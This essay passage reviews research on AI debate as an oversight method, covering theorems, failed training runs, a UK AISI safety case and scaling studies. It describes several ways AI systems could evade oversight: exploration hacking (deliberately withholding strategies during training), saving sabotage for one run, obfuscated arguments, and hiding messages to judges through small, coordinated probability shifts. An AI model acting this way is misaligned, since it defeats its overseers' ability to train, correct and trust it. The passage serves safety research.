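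Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 40 of 60 studies are favourable. To remove the majority, an estimator must cast doubt on ten of the 40. If it spreads the doubt evenly, its estimate for each favourable study drops to 75%, and the prover can pick any of them and win a bet worth 25 points. Here ρ is 4. If the claim had needed all 60 studies to be right, the estimator could have hidden the same lie with an error of under two points in each estimate.

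A prover can't expect to gain from a false argument, even an unstable one, but an honest prover may go unrewarded if its argument is unstable. The protocol deals with obfuscated arguments partly by giving up on honest arguments that look like them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that it won't be able to settle some questions even when both models know the answer. For mathematics, where one bad step ruins a proof, they suggest asking for proofs that a computer can check and keeping debate for less exact claims.

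A prover can also make an argument more stable by supplying several independent pieces of evidence for each claim. In this case safety does depend on the evidence being independent, but the rules do not test for that, so the twelve water trials that shared a faulty acidity meter would pass.

### What the theorem leaves to training

The main result concerns Stackelberg equilibria, in which one player (here, the prover) commits to a strategy and the other then makes the best reply to it. If the prover knows the answers to its subclaims and its arguments are stable, it answers almost all questions correctly at or near any such equilibrium.

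The conditions are strict. With ρ at 4 and two rounds of splitting, the theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers if each condition fails on at most about one question in 6,400. Real training might do well with many more exceptions, but the guarantee would not apply.

The incentive for honesty is also small. Against an honest estimator, an honest prover earns only its opening reward, which is 1/ρ^(d+1) for d rounds of splitting. That is 1/64 in the same example and 1/4,096 with five rounds. A bet in the last round can win or lose nearly a whole point, so a training algorithm would have to detect the reward for honesty among much larger random swings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect training to need a number of debates proportional to ρ^d before it gets a useful signal. For stable arguments, this is far fewer than checking every branch would take, but it still grows quickly with depth.

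The bound on the estimator's effort grows even faster with the number of subclaims per round, including a factor of about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. This is an upper limit, and a trained model might find good probabilities with much less effort. The drug review makes stability look easy because it has 60 studies, but the bound is far too large to be practical if a single round covers them all.

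The largest gap is in how the proof obtains its estimator. The proof uses an algorithm that starts with an estimator that spreads its probabilities evenly, finds bets the prover would win, and corrects the probabilities until no such bets remain. Each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that this algorithm "cannot be run". Its purpose is to show that a good estimator of limited size exists. A developer would have to find one by ordinary training, which the paper does not guarantee will work. It recommends updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover, so that the prover always learns against something close to a best reply.

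### Training the protocol with small models

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) followed that advice. The experiment used multiple-choice questions about long passages, from the collection whose stories most earlier debate experiments used. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. Two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open model, played the prover and the estimator, and both could read the passage. At the end, two stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge, using a majority vote over several checks.

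Training ran for up to 100 iterations. The estimator learned after every iteration and the prover after every fifth. The estimator's score was the Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth, so lower is better. An estimator that always outputs 50% scores 0.25, and one that outputs 90% and is right nine times out of ten scores 0.09.

| Measure | What a successful run would show | What happened with the 1B model |
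|---|---|---|
| Estimator's Brier score | A steady fall | Large swings, with a hint of early improvement |
| Estimator's accuracy | A steady rise | Stayed close to 0.6 |
| Prover's average reward | A rise to a positive level | Mostly negative, with brief positive spikes |
| Prover's distance from the starting model | Some growth | Almost none |

Guan and Hou also tried models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The Brier score kept fluctuating, and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The 8B run took four days to complete 120 iterations.

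According to the paper's abstract, the agents settled into degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or into uninformative equilibria. But in the results, the prover hardly changed, and Guan and Hou say that a frozen one would probably have behaved much the same. In the Qwen and DeepMind experiments, by contrast, training clearly taught the models new behaviour, some of it bad.

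A sample debate from the 3B model suggests what went wrong. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator put nearly everything at about 50%, even though it had access to the passage. If the subclaims are irrelevant, a person's verdict on the last one provides no evidence about the original answer, and neither player can learn much from the reward.

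### What the failure is evidence of

Guan and Hou argue that the problem is structural and not merely one of scale, but their experiment can't establish this. The prover was updated once every five iterations, which gave it 20 updates in 100 iterations, and each update included a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the Qwen experiment, the critic's tricks took about 50 steps of 512 debates each to appear. A prover that has barely changed after 20 updates may just need more. Guan and Hou also list model size, computing power and shallow debates among the likely causes, which is in tension with their claim that the problem is structural.

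The game also differed from the one in the theorem. The estimator trained on truth labels obtained from the stronger models, so its reward did not come from the prover's losing bets. Guan and Hou also compare the trained players only with untrained ones. They had planned a conventional debate as a baseline, in which a challenger picks a subclaim to attack, but they report no figures for it. If the same small models had failed at that too, the cause would probably be the models rather than the protocol.

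Nor did the experiment test the protocol's main purpose. Guan and Hou built no arguments with hidden flaws and did not measure obfuscation.

The theorem still stands, because it describes what an equilibrium would be like if the prover could answer its own subclaims, and a model that writes irrelevant subclaims is far from meeting that condition. The runs do illustrate that training can fail to reach an equilibrium that exists. Lechner and colleagues' proofs are better evidence for this, because no increase in model size or training time would change them.

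I would not dismiss the experiment, though.

The theory assumes a fixed rule for splitting a claim and combining the answers. A language model has to invent the split in ordinary prose, and these models could not do it. A developer could not have learned from the proof that this step might be the first to fail.

Guan and Hou's plan for further work addresses these problems one at a time. They would first make the final verdicts reliable, for instance by using claims that a program can check against the passage. Next, they would collect coherent subclaims by prompting, train the estimator on those alone until its probabilities were accurate, and then train both players together. Last, they would run tests with hidden flaws. This order is sensible because a failure at any stage would have fewer possible causes than the failure they got. It would help to add questions with a stable argument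 built in, such as whether most witnesses in a story give the same account.

A different protocol might also be easier to learn. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best probabilities depend on the prover's strategy, so its target moves whenever the prover changes. Li and colleagues expect training to be much more stable in their later protocol, where the best strategy does not depend on the opponent. Their critic chooses which subclaim to examine by solving a small optimisation problem. An ordinary program could do that, leaving only the prover to train. The prover would still have to write subclaims that bear on the question, so the most basic failure in Guan and Hou's runs could happen again.

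### Which parts need proof and which need measurement

UK AISI's safety case sketch shows where a theorem and a training run would each fit in an argument that a real system is safe. It imagines an AI company using an agent to do AI research inside a sealed datacentre. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper, after which the company resets the datacentre. The main worry is that the agent might sabotage the research. The argument that it won't rests on four claims:

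1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent rarely makes mistakes.
3. Its error rate stays low while the company is using it.
4. An error rate that low is not enough to cause a disaster.

The sketch breaks these down further and names the evidence that each part would need.

| Claim | Part of the claim | Support the sketch proposes |
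|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debaters of realistic power could play the equilibrium | Proof |
| 1 | Training has settled down | Measurement: rewards level off and the outputs look reasonable |
| 1 | Ordinary training can find the equilibrium | Weak: a result for much simpler games |
| 1 | Exploration hacking is the main remaining danger | None: "mostly a hunch" |
| 1 | The models have not held back good strategies | None yet: no reliable method exists |
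| 2 | Debate gives the answer that examining every branch would give | Proof |
| 2 | Human judgements are good enough | Measurement: trial debates, some with known answers |
| 2 | Small errors do not change the answer | None: the evidence box is blank |
| 3 | Continued training prevents drift | Checks that the company has set it up properly |
| 4 | The agent cannot do enough damage | Analysis of possible attacks, and a calculation |

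Proof could support two parts of this argument where measurement could not replace it. The first is that an honest equilibrium exists, which a training run can't establish by showing that rewards have stopped rising. The second is that debate gives the same answer as examining every branch of a large argument, which nobody can do. But a proof can't show that a particular run has converged or that a particular group of people judges chemistry well.

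Guan and Hou's experiment belongs in the third row, where the sketch is weak. UK AISI notes that simple games of this type can be solved quickly, but that language models do not play simple games. It also suspects that debate may be slow to learn, because a model that has learned something from many examples might need an enormous argument to justify it step by step. The failed runs slightly support this suspicion.

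Freezing the prover and continuing to train the estimator, as UK AISI suggests, would test the claim about equilibrium more directly than watching rewards level off. If the prover's reward then drops sharply, the estimator had not been making its best reply, so the two were not at an equilibrium. A steady reward is reassuring only if the extra training was good enough to find a better reply if one existed.

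The second claim also needs a theoretical argument that this kind of debate leads to the truth. UK AISI points out that a prover might use one term in different senses in different subclaims, as the dishonest debater did with the iceberg in earlier experiments. Cross-examination guards against this, but prover-estimator debate has no equivalent defence, so the solution to obfuscated arguments has reintroduced the problem of ambiguous terms.

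The fourth claim depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose sabotage takes five bad actions, and the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run. If 0.1% of its actions are bad and they occur at random, about 0.4% of runs will contain five or more. If 1% are bad, about 97% will. A company could not tell which case it was in from a theorem that guarantees only a "small" error rate. An agent that wanted to do harm would also not make its errors at random. It could behave well for many runs and save its bad actions for one, which is why the sketch requires that runs cannot coordinate.

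Stability looks like the easiest blank box to start filling. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small wherever people weigh many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in medicine or law, but they give no measurements. Researchers could ask existing models to defend answers known to be right, have people check that the subclaims support each answer, and then work out how few subclaims would have to be wrong to overturn it. This would require no debate training. If most good arguments on questions like the one about the city's water turned out to depend on a single study, theorists would know they needed a different protocol before anyone paid to train models with this one.

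## Can experiments on today's models reveal the failures of stronger ones?

Researchers hope to use debate on systems more capable than any person, but all their experiments have used people or models whose work people can still mostly check. Geoffrey Irving considers this a serious gap. He told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he expects some kind of "phase shift" between human-level AI and superintelligence, and that none of today's data comes from systems beyond that shift.

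Irving's distrust comes partly from working on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, around 2022. Sparrow was fairly good at answering factual questions without saying anything racist. When the team added poetry to its training, it still answered factual questions well but readily wrote racist poems. The interviewer suggested that a more capable model would not make this mistake. Irving replied that Claude Fable, a much newer model, had just treated his question about a rental contract as a possible cyberattack. That may show only that a safeguard misfired, but Sparrow is a fair example of good behaviour failing to carry over to a new kind of task.

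Irving's evidence from debate itself is that models lose accuracy after a few exchanges, whereas people can argue for hours over dozens or hundreds of points. A superintelligent debater would not have this limitation, so he is confident that current experiments are in the wrong regime. The published results are slightly less negative. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made almost no difference to the verdict in either direction, and Kenton and colleagues found that one rebuttal helped a weakened judge. But no experiment with language models seems to have shown a benefit from a tenth exchange. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a list of research problems, notes that positive results beyond two turns have been hard to demonstrate even with frontier models.

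In its 2025 research agenda, UK AISI wrote that "pure empirics based on current models may be too weak" to ensure sufficient safety, and that full formal verification might be too hard. It proposed a compromise called an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that training will meet some specification if it has enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. Experiments would then help show that real training behaves as the proof requires.

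Irving also sees a role for experiments. He describes three ways to "buy the future", meaning to learn about superintelligence before it exists. Researchers can study the most advanced models available, design a small experiment that reproduces an obstacle they expect later, or write down a mathematical model. He thinks the big laboratories rely too heavily on studying their latest models. His objection is therefore much weaker against experiments designed to reproduce a particular expected failure.

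People who raise this objection worry that some failures may need abilities that current models lack, and that a model may hide its best strategies during training. They also worry that researchers may generalize too far from tasks that people can check, and may fix only the faults they can see.

### Failures that need more capability

A debater has to be quite skilled to build an obfuscated argument, a long false argument whose flaw nobody can locate. A weaker debater will resort to bold type and invented quotations instead, so finding no obfuscated arguments in its transcripts tells researchers little about whether stronger debaters will use them.

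Experimenters can reply that they can test many models of different strengths and look for a trend in the results. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* for debate and three other games in which a weaker model tries to oversee a stronger one.

The researchers measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91% of the time. In the debate game, two debaters argued for assigned, opposite answers over three rounds, and another model judged without seeing the article the question came from. The researchers used 20 questions from each of four datasets and rated each model separately as a judge and as a debater.

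More capable models were better judges on three of the four datasets, but they were no better at beating the judge as debaters. Engels and colleagues expected the second result, because a more persuasive liar also faces a more persuasive opponent. They call the pattern promising because oversight improves with capability, while the models being overseen gain no advantage over the judge.

They then estimated that, across a gap of 400 points, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other games. Debate's higher rate doesn't show that it is much safer, because a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins.

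The 51.7% is also an extrapolation. The models in the debate experiment had ratings from 1103 to 1377, so no judge was more than 274 points behind the debaters. The estimate assumes that the trends continue in a straight line beyond that range. Engels and colleagues' own theory gives a reason to doubt this. It describes skill at a game, E, as a function of general ability, g:

- E = E₁ when g is below a threshold g₁
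- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- E = E₂ when g is above g₂

A small increase in ability doesn't help a model that is too weak for the game. Above a certain threshold, more ability steadily improves the model's play, until it reaches a second threshold where it can't play any better. The researchers saw this pattern in a simple counting game, where the weakest models played badly and the strongest had all found the winning strategy.

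Debaters' ratings may have stayed flat because their opponents improved equally, as Engels and colleagues believe, or because every model tested was below the threshold for some more effective kind of deception. Data from the flat part of the curve can't show where the slope begins, which is a mathematical version of Irving's worry.

The models also weren't trained to debate, and the study left out possible collusion between debaters. So it is weak evidence about superhuman debaters, but the method is worth using again. Researchers could fit the curves using only the weaker half of today's models, predict how the stronger half will do, and then test them. If such predictions were repeatedly accurate, there would be reason to trust the next one. A large error would indicate roughly how far ahead these experiments can be used to predict.

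### Judges one generation behind

Another reply is that developers can work up from today's models to superintelligence one generation at a time. Kenton and colleagues think developers may use each generation of models to judge the next. If they do, the judge need never be much weaker than the model it judges. They also expect debate to scale better than other defences against reward hacking, because the critic improves along with the proposer.

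Taking smaller steps narrows each gap but adds more of them. Engels and colleagues study a chain of this kind, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so if each works 95% of the time and failures are independent, a chain of ten steps will work only about 60% of the time.

In Engels and colleagues' calculations, though, several small steps often work better than one large one, because the overseer never faces an opponent far above its own level. But when the game favours the model being overseen even at equal ability, a single step is best, since each extra step gives the overseer another chance to lose. It is therefore worth measuring whether debate favours the judge or the debaters at equal ability, and researchers can do this with existing models.

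The first models in the chain also have to behave well. Irving points out that a perfectly behaved superintelligence could supervise the training of all weaker models. But developers have to train the weaker models first, so a flaw in an early judge may pass to its successors. A single round of debate training can't reveal how such errors build up. Researchers could train several small models in sequence, each judging the next, and compare the last one's answers with an answer key that none of them had seen.

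### A model that holds back

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model does. If a critic has a 10% chance of raising a certain strong objection each time it responds, the objection will appear at least once in eight attempts at the same question about 57% of the time. The judge will score the attempts that include it highly, and the training algorithm will make such objections more common. If the critic raises the objection only once in 10,000 attempts, it will appear in fewer than one in a thousand sets of eight, so training will rarely have a chance to reinforce it.

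A model that understood this could keep its behaviour from changing by deliberately avoiding strategies that training would otherwise strengthen. Researchers call this exploration hacking. In the water example, a critic might detect that the trial on page 61 used the wrong kind of water but never mention it. Reports that misuse the trial would keep winning, so the proposer would never learn to stop misusing it.

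Developers would find this hard to notice, because the critic's reward would level off as it does when a model has learned all it can. Kenton and colleagues took a similar levelling-off in their run as a sign that the players had stopped improving. There is no particular reason to think their model was holding back, but with a more capable and less trustworthy model, the same curve could mean either that it had stopped improving or that it was holding back.

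Exploration hacking is a problem for theorists too, because a proof about optimal play does not solve it. UK AISI points out that it can cause harm even when every strategy that earns the highest reward is safe, since the model never reaches any of those strategies.

Experimenters respond by training a model to have a particular fault, then testing whether their methods can detect or remove it. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to hold back in this way. They found that the models could resist further training, though monitoring could detect them. Researchers can now study exploration hacking in practice, rather than only as a hypothesis, before any model is known to have done it unprompted.

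For debate, UK AISI suggests a contest between two teams. A red team gives a model bad goals, using any data and training methods within a limit on computing power. A second team then applies debate training without knowing what the red team did, and the result depends on how much of the bad behaviour remains. This would be a much harder test than DeepMind's, in which the players were prompted to mislead and training soon overrode the prompt. Debate training could also make a hidden fault worse, which UK AISI notes has sometimes happened when models were trained against adversarial examples.

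UK AISI also proposes sampling many responses from a trusted model to estimate what a suspect model should be able to find. If the trusted model found serious objections in 50 attempts and the suspect model, trained as a critic, never raised any of them, developers would have reason to investigate. The method works only while a trusted model is nearly as capable as the suspect one.

Test models are limited to the faults that researchers thought to build into them. A stronger model may develop a fault that nobody anticipated, or hide a familiar one better. But theorists also have to imagine a failure before they can model it. In this case, theory helped identify the danger, and experiments are the best way to find out which defences work.

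### Tasks that people can check

Most debate experiments use questions with known answers, although debate is meant for questions that have none. UK AISI warns that alignment methods may work unusually well on tasks that people can easily oversee, so these tasks may hide how the methods fail.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a related difficulty. Debate adds nothing on simple tasks that ordinary human feedback already handles well, and training never gets started on tasks that are too complex for current models. Using a weaker model as the judge creates a gap in ability between the debaters and the judge, but the judge may not be able to follow the arguments, which would make its verdicts too noisy to learn from.

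Experimenters can reply, as Arcadia does, that checkable tasks are still a good way to reject a protocol. Success on these tasks is weak grounds for approving one, however, and neither Elasky and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues claim that their results carry over to less clear-cut questions.

Researchers could narrow the gap by using questions whose answers arrive later. UK AISI gives the example of advice on designing an experiment, which nobody can judge properly until someone has run the experiment. Researchers could have models debate whether phosphate reduced lead in a city that has finished a trial but not published the results. The debate would involve the usual messy evidence, with no program to settle it, but the researchers would still get an answer when the city published. They would need many such cases, since a good argument can lead to a wrong prediction by bad luck.

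UK AISI suggests testing an assumption of the theory instead of the final answer. If a proof shows that debate works on hard questions as long as small errors don't change the conclusion, researchers can introduce small errors and check whether the conclusion changes, without needing a superhuman task. The experiment supports a claim about stronger systems only through the proof, so that claim also depends on the proof's other assumptions.

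### Fixing the faults that show

Developers usually respond to reward hacking by finding a trick and changing the rules or the training data to prevent it. UK AISI thinks this process is likely to leave behind the tricks that are harder to catch. Suppose a judge has 20 weaknesses and the developers' tests can detect 15 of them. After the developers fix those 15, their tests find no problems, but the debaters can still win by exploiting the other five, so training pushes them towards the weaknesses that the tests can't detect.

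Irving argues that this is worse for safety than for ordinary performance. While developing AlphaGo, he said, DeepMind had a version that seemed superhuman when it played itself, until a human player beat it easily. The team changed something and tried again. Developers eventually notice errors that make a model weak, because the model isn't useful. He imagines a superintelligent system for which capability errors and alignment errors each happen 20% of the time. After a capability error, the developer loses one generation of models, but an alignment error may let the model take control, leaving no chance to try again.

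DeepMind's word limit for critics stopped one visible trick but didn't make the judge harder to fool. This is the kind of fix UK AISI has in mind. Kenton and colleagues hope to replace the limit with something that allows fuller arguments.

The physics debates at OpenAI are a good counterexample, however. After each fix, the people playing the liar looked for a new way to win, which led the researchers to discover obfuscated arguments. If the team had stopped as soon as judges reached 90% accuracy, it might have missed the problem.

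So the danger depends largely on when researchers stop. If they stop at a good score, the remaining faults will tend to stay hidden. They have a better chance of finding those faults if they hire someone to try to break each new version, at least while people or trusted models can still tell when an attempt has succeeded, which they might not be able to do with a superhuman debater.

### Have AI models produced obfuscated arguments?

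Obfuscated arguments are the clearest test of whether experiments can give early warning, because researchers have known what to look for since 2020. In its 2025 agenda, UK AISI listed as an open question whether these arguments "actually emerge as predicted" in debates between AI models, and asked for a dataset to find out. No one seems to have demonstrated them in such debates since.

The training experiments of 2026 don't show how stronger models would fail, because their critics learned crude tricks whose flaws an opponent can usually spot.

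This is weak evidence that obfuscated arguments are rare. A model in training will tend to find the easiest way to win, and shouting was enough to sway some of these judges. Most of the tasks also allowed a short, decisive objection, such as an input that makes a program fail. Critics had at most 150 words and debates had at most one rebuttal, which left little room to explore an argument with hundreds of parts. Irving's explanation is that the known obstacles don't yet appear at the current scale. It is also possible that few researchers have tried hard to produce them.

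Researchers could try this now with numbers like the one in Barnes and Christiano's example, whose factors neither debater could find. They can make such numbers by multiplying two large primes and keeping the primes secret. They would then know which part of a false argument was wrong, while both models would have to guess. The experiment could measure whether the judge is fooled, whether prover-estimator debate does better, and whether these results change as the models improve.

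It would not show whether training leads models to invent such arguments on ordinary questions. To test that, researchers would need to train debaters against a judge that sees through the crude tactics, on questions where false arguments can't be refuted quickly. They would then check whether the critic can find the flaws in the false arguments that win.

Even so, human debaters found this problem years before AI models could have produced it, which supports the experimenters' case. The debaters were better at arguing than the models of the time and had a reason to win, but none of them was superhuman. This is what Irving means by a small experiment that captures a later obstacle, and it is a strong reason not to equate experiments with tests on today's models.

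### Does the theory describe the right systems?

Theorists face a similar difficulty, because a theorem about superintelligent debaters is useful only if real ones resemble the players in the theorem, and nobody can check that yet.

Irving thinks that people and models both reason largely by heuristics, or learned shortcuts. A person asked a hard question may guess the answer at once and then produce convincing reasons for it, and a model can do the same. The main debate theorems describe players by how much computing power they have, and they often assume that a correct answer comes with steps someone can check. Irving says that no one has found a good mathematical description of a fast reasoner with a large stock of heuristics. He thinks finding one might take only six months or a year of work, but until someone does, the theory lacks a good model of the systems it is meant for.

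His hope comes from physics, where an engineer can predict how a steel beam will bend without knowing anything about its atoms. A theory of alignment might likewise ignore the details of how a neural network works. One weakness in the comparison is that engineers could load real beams and measure them, while theorists of superintelligence have no superintelligent system to test.

Irving's answer is to check theories against what researchers have already seen. For example, training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated ways, which is called emergent misalignment. He would like a simple mathematical model of training that reproduces this and similar effects, which theorists could then use to compare methods. That would make a theory more believable, but the evidence would again come from today's models, and the theory would still have to hold after the phase shift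 he expects.

Asymptotic guarantees also leave a gap, because a proof that training succeeds with enough resources may not show whether a particular company has enough. UK AISI said in 2025 that it was far from being able to build a safety case on such guarantees. It added that theory at the time predicted debate would not lead to approximate honesty, because of obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover-estimator debate soon afterwards, but its guarantee holds only for arguments that small errors cannot overturn.

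Theory still has an advantage over experiment on some questions, because a proof can cover debaters of any strength that meet its conditions, and no set of experiments can do that. But this broader coverage doesn't help if the conditions describe the wrong kind of system.

### Correct verdicts that still mislead

A theory can also leave out a kind of harm. Most work on debate is about whether the judge reaches the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can help the judge reach the right verdict and still use the debate for another purpose.

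In one of their examples, a debater correctly proves that a bridge is unsafe, but chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. Nobody asked about the cause, and no opponent has reason to dispute it. The judge reaches the right answer about the bridge but also forms a view about who is to blame. In the water example, a proposer could correctly recommend phosphate while citing only trials that used one supplier's product.

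Holland and colleagues analyse hidden messages in the doubly-efficient protocol with cross-examination, where the proposer reports a probability for each step of a long computation. People's answers vary, so the rules have to tolerate small errors. A proposer can therefore raise every report slightly to signal one thing, or lower them all slightly to signal another. If the shift is small enough, the proposer wins almost as often as it would without the message.

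The leaked information grows with Δ²T, where Δ is the size of the shift and T is the number of steps, until the judge's view of the debate reveals the whole message. For the most stable computations the protocol allows, the proof covers shifts of up to about 1/2,400, or 0.04 percentage points. At that size, Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million (2,400²) steps. A debater writing ordinary prose has far more freedom over what to mention and how to phrase it, so it might need only a few paragraphs to leak as much.

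Holland and colleagues also offer a partial remedy, which lets the critic object when the proposer's reports have drifted in the same direction over many steps, even if no single report is far enough off to challenge. The smallest drift the check can detect shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of steps checked, and 256 steps are enough to catch a steady shift of 1/2,400. The check gives the judge more work and only stops this particular way of sending a message.

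Their result shows that a developer could satisfy the earlier theorems and still have a debater that influences people on matters outside the question. This is consistent with the theorems, which never guaranteed that a debate would convey only the verdict. The usual experiments would not detect this influence either, because judge accuracy and proposer accuracy would both be high.

Researchers could test for it with current models. They could give one debater a secret second aim, such as making the judge favour a certain supplier, and tell it to win the debate honestly. Judges would answer questions about both the supplier and the water before and after reading the debate. If their opinions of the supplier shifted while their verdicts stayed correct, the researchers would have measured, in ordinary language, a problem that has so far been shown only in a proof.
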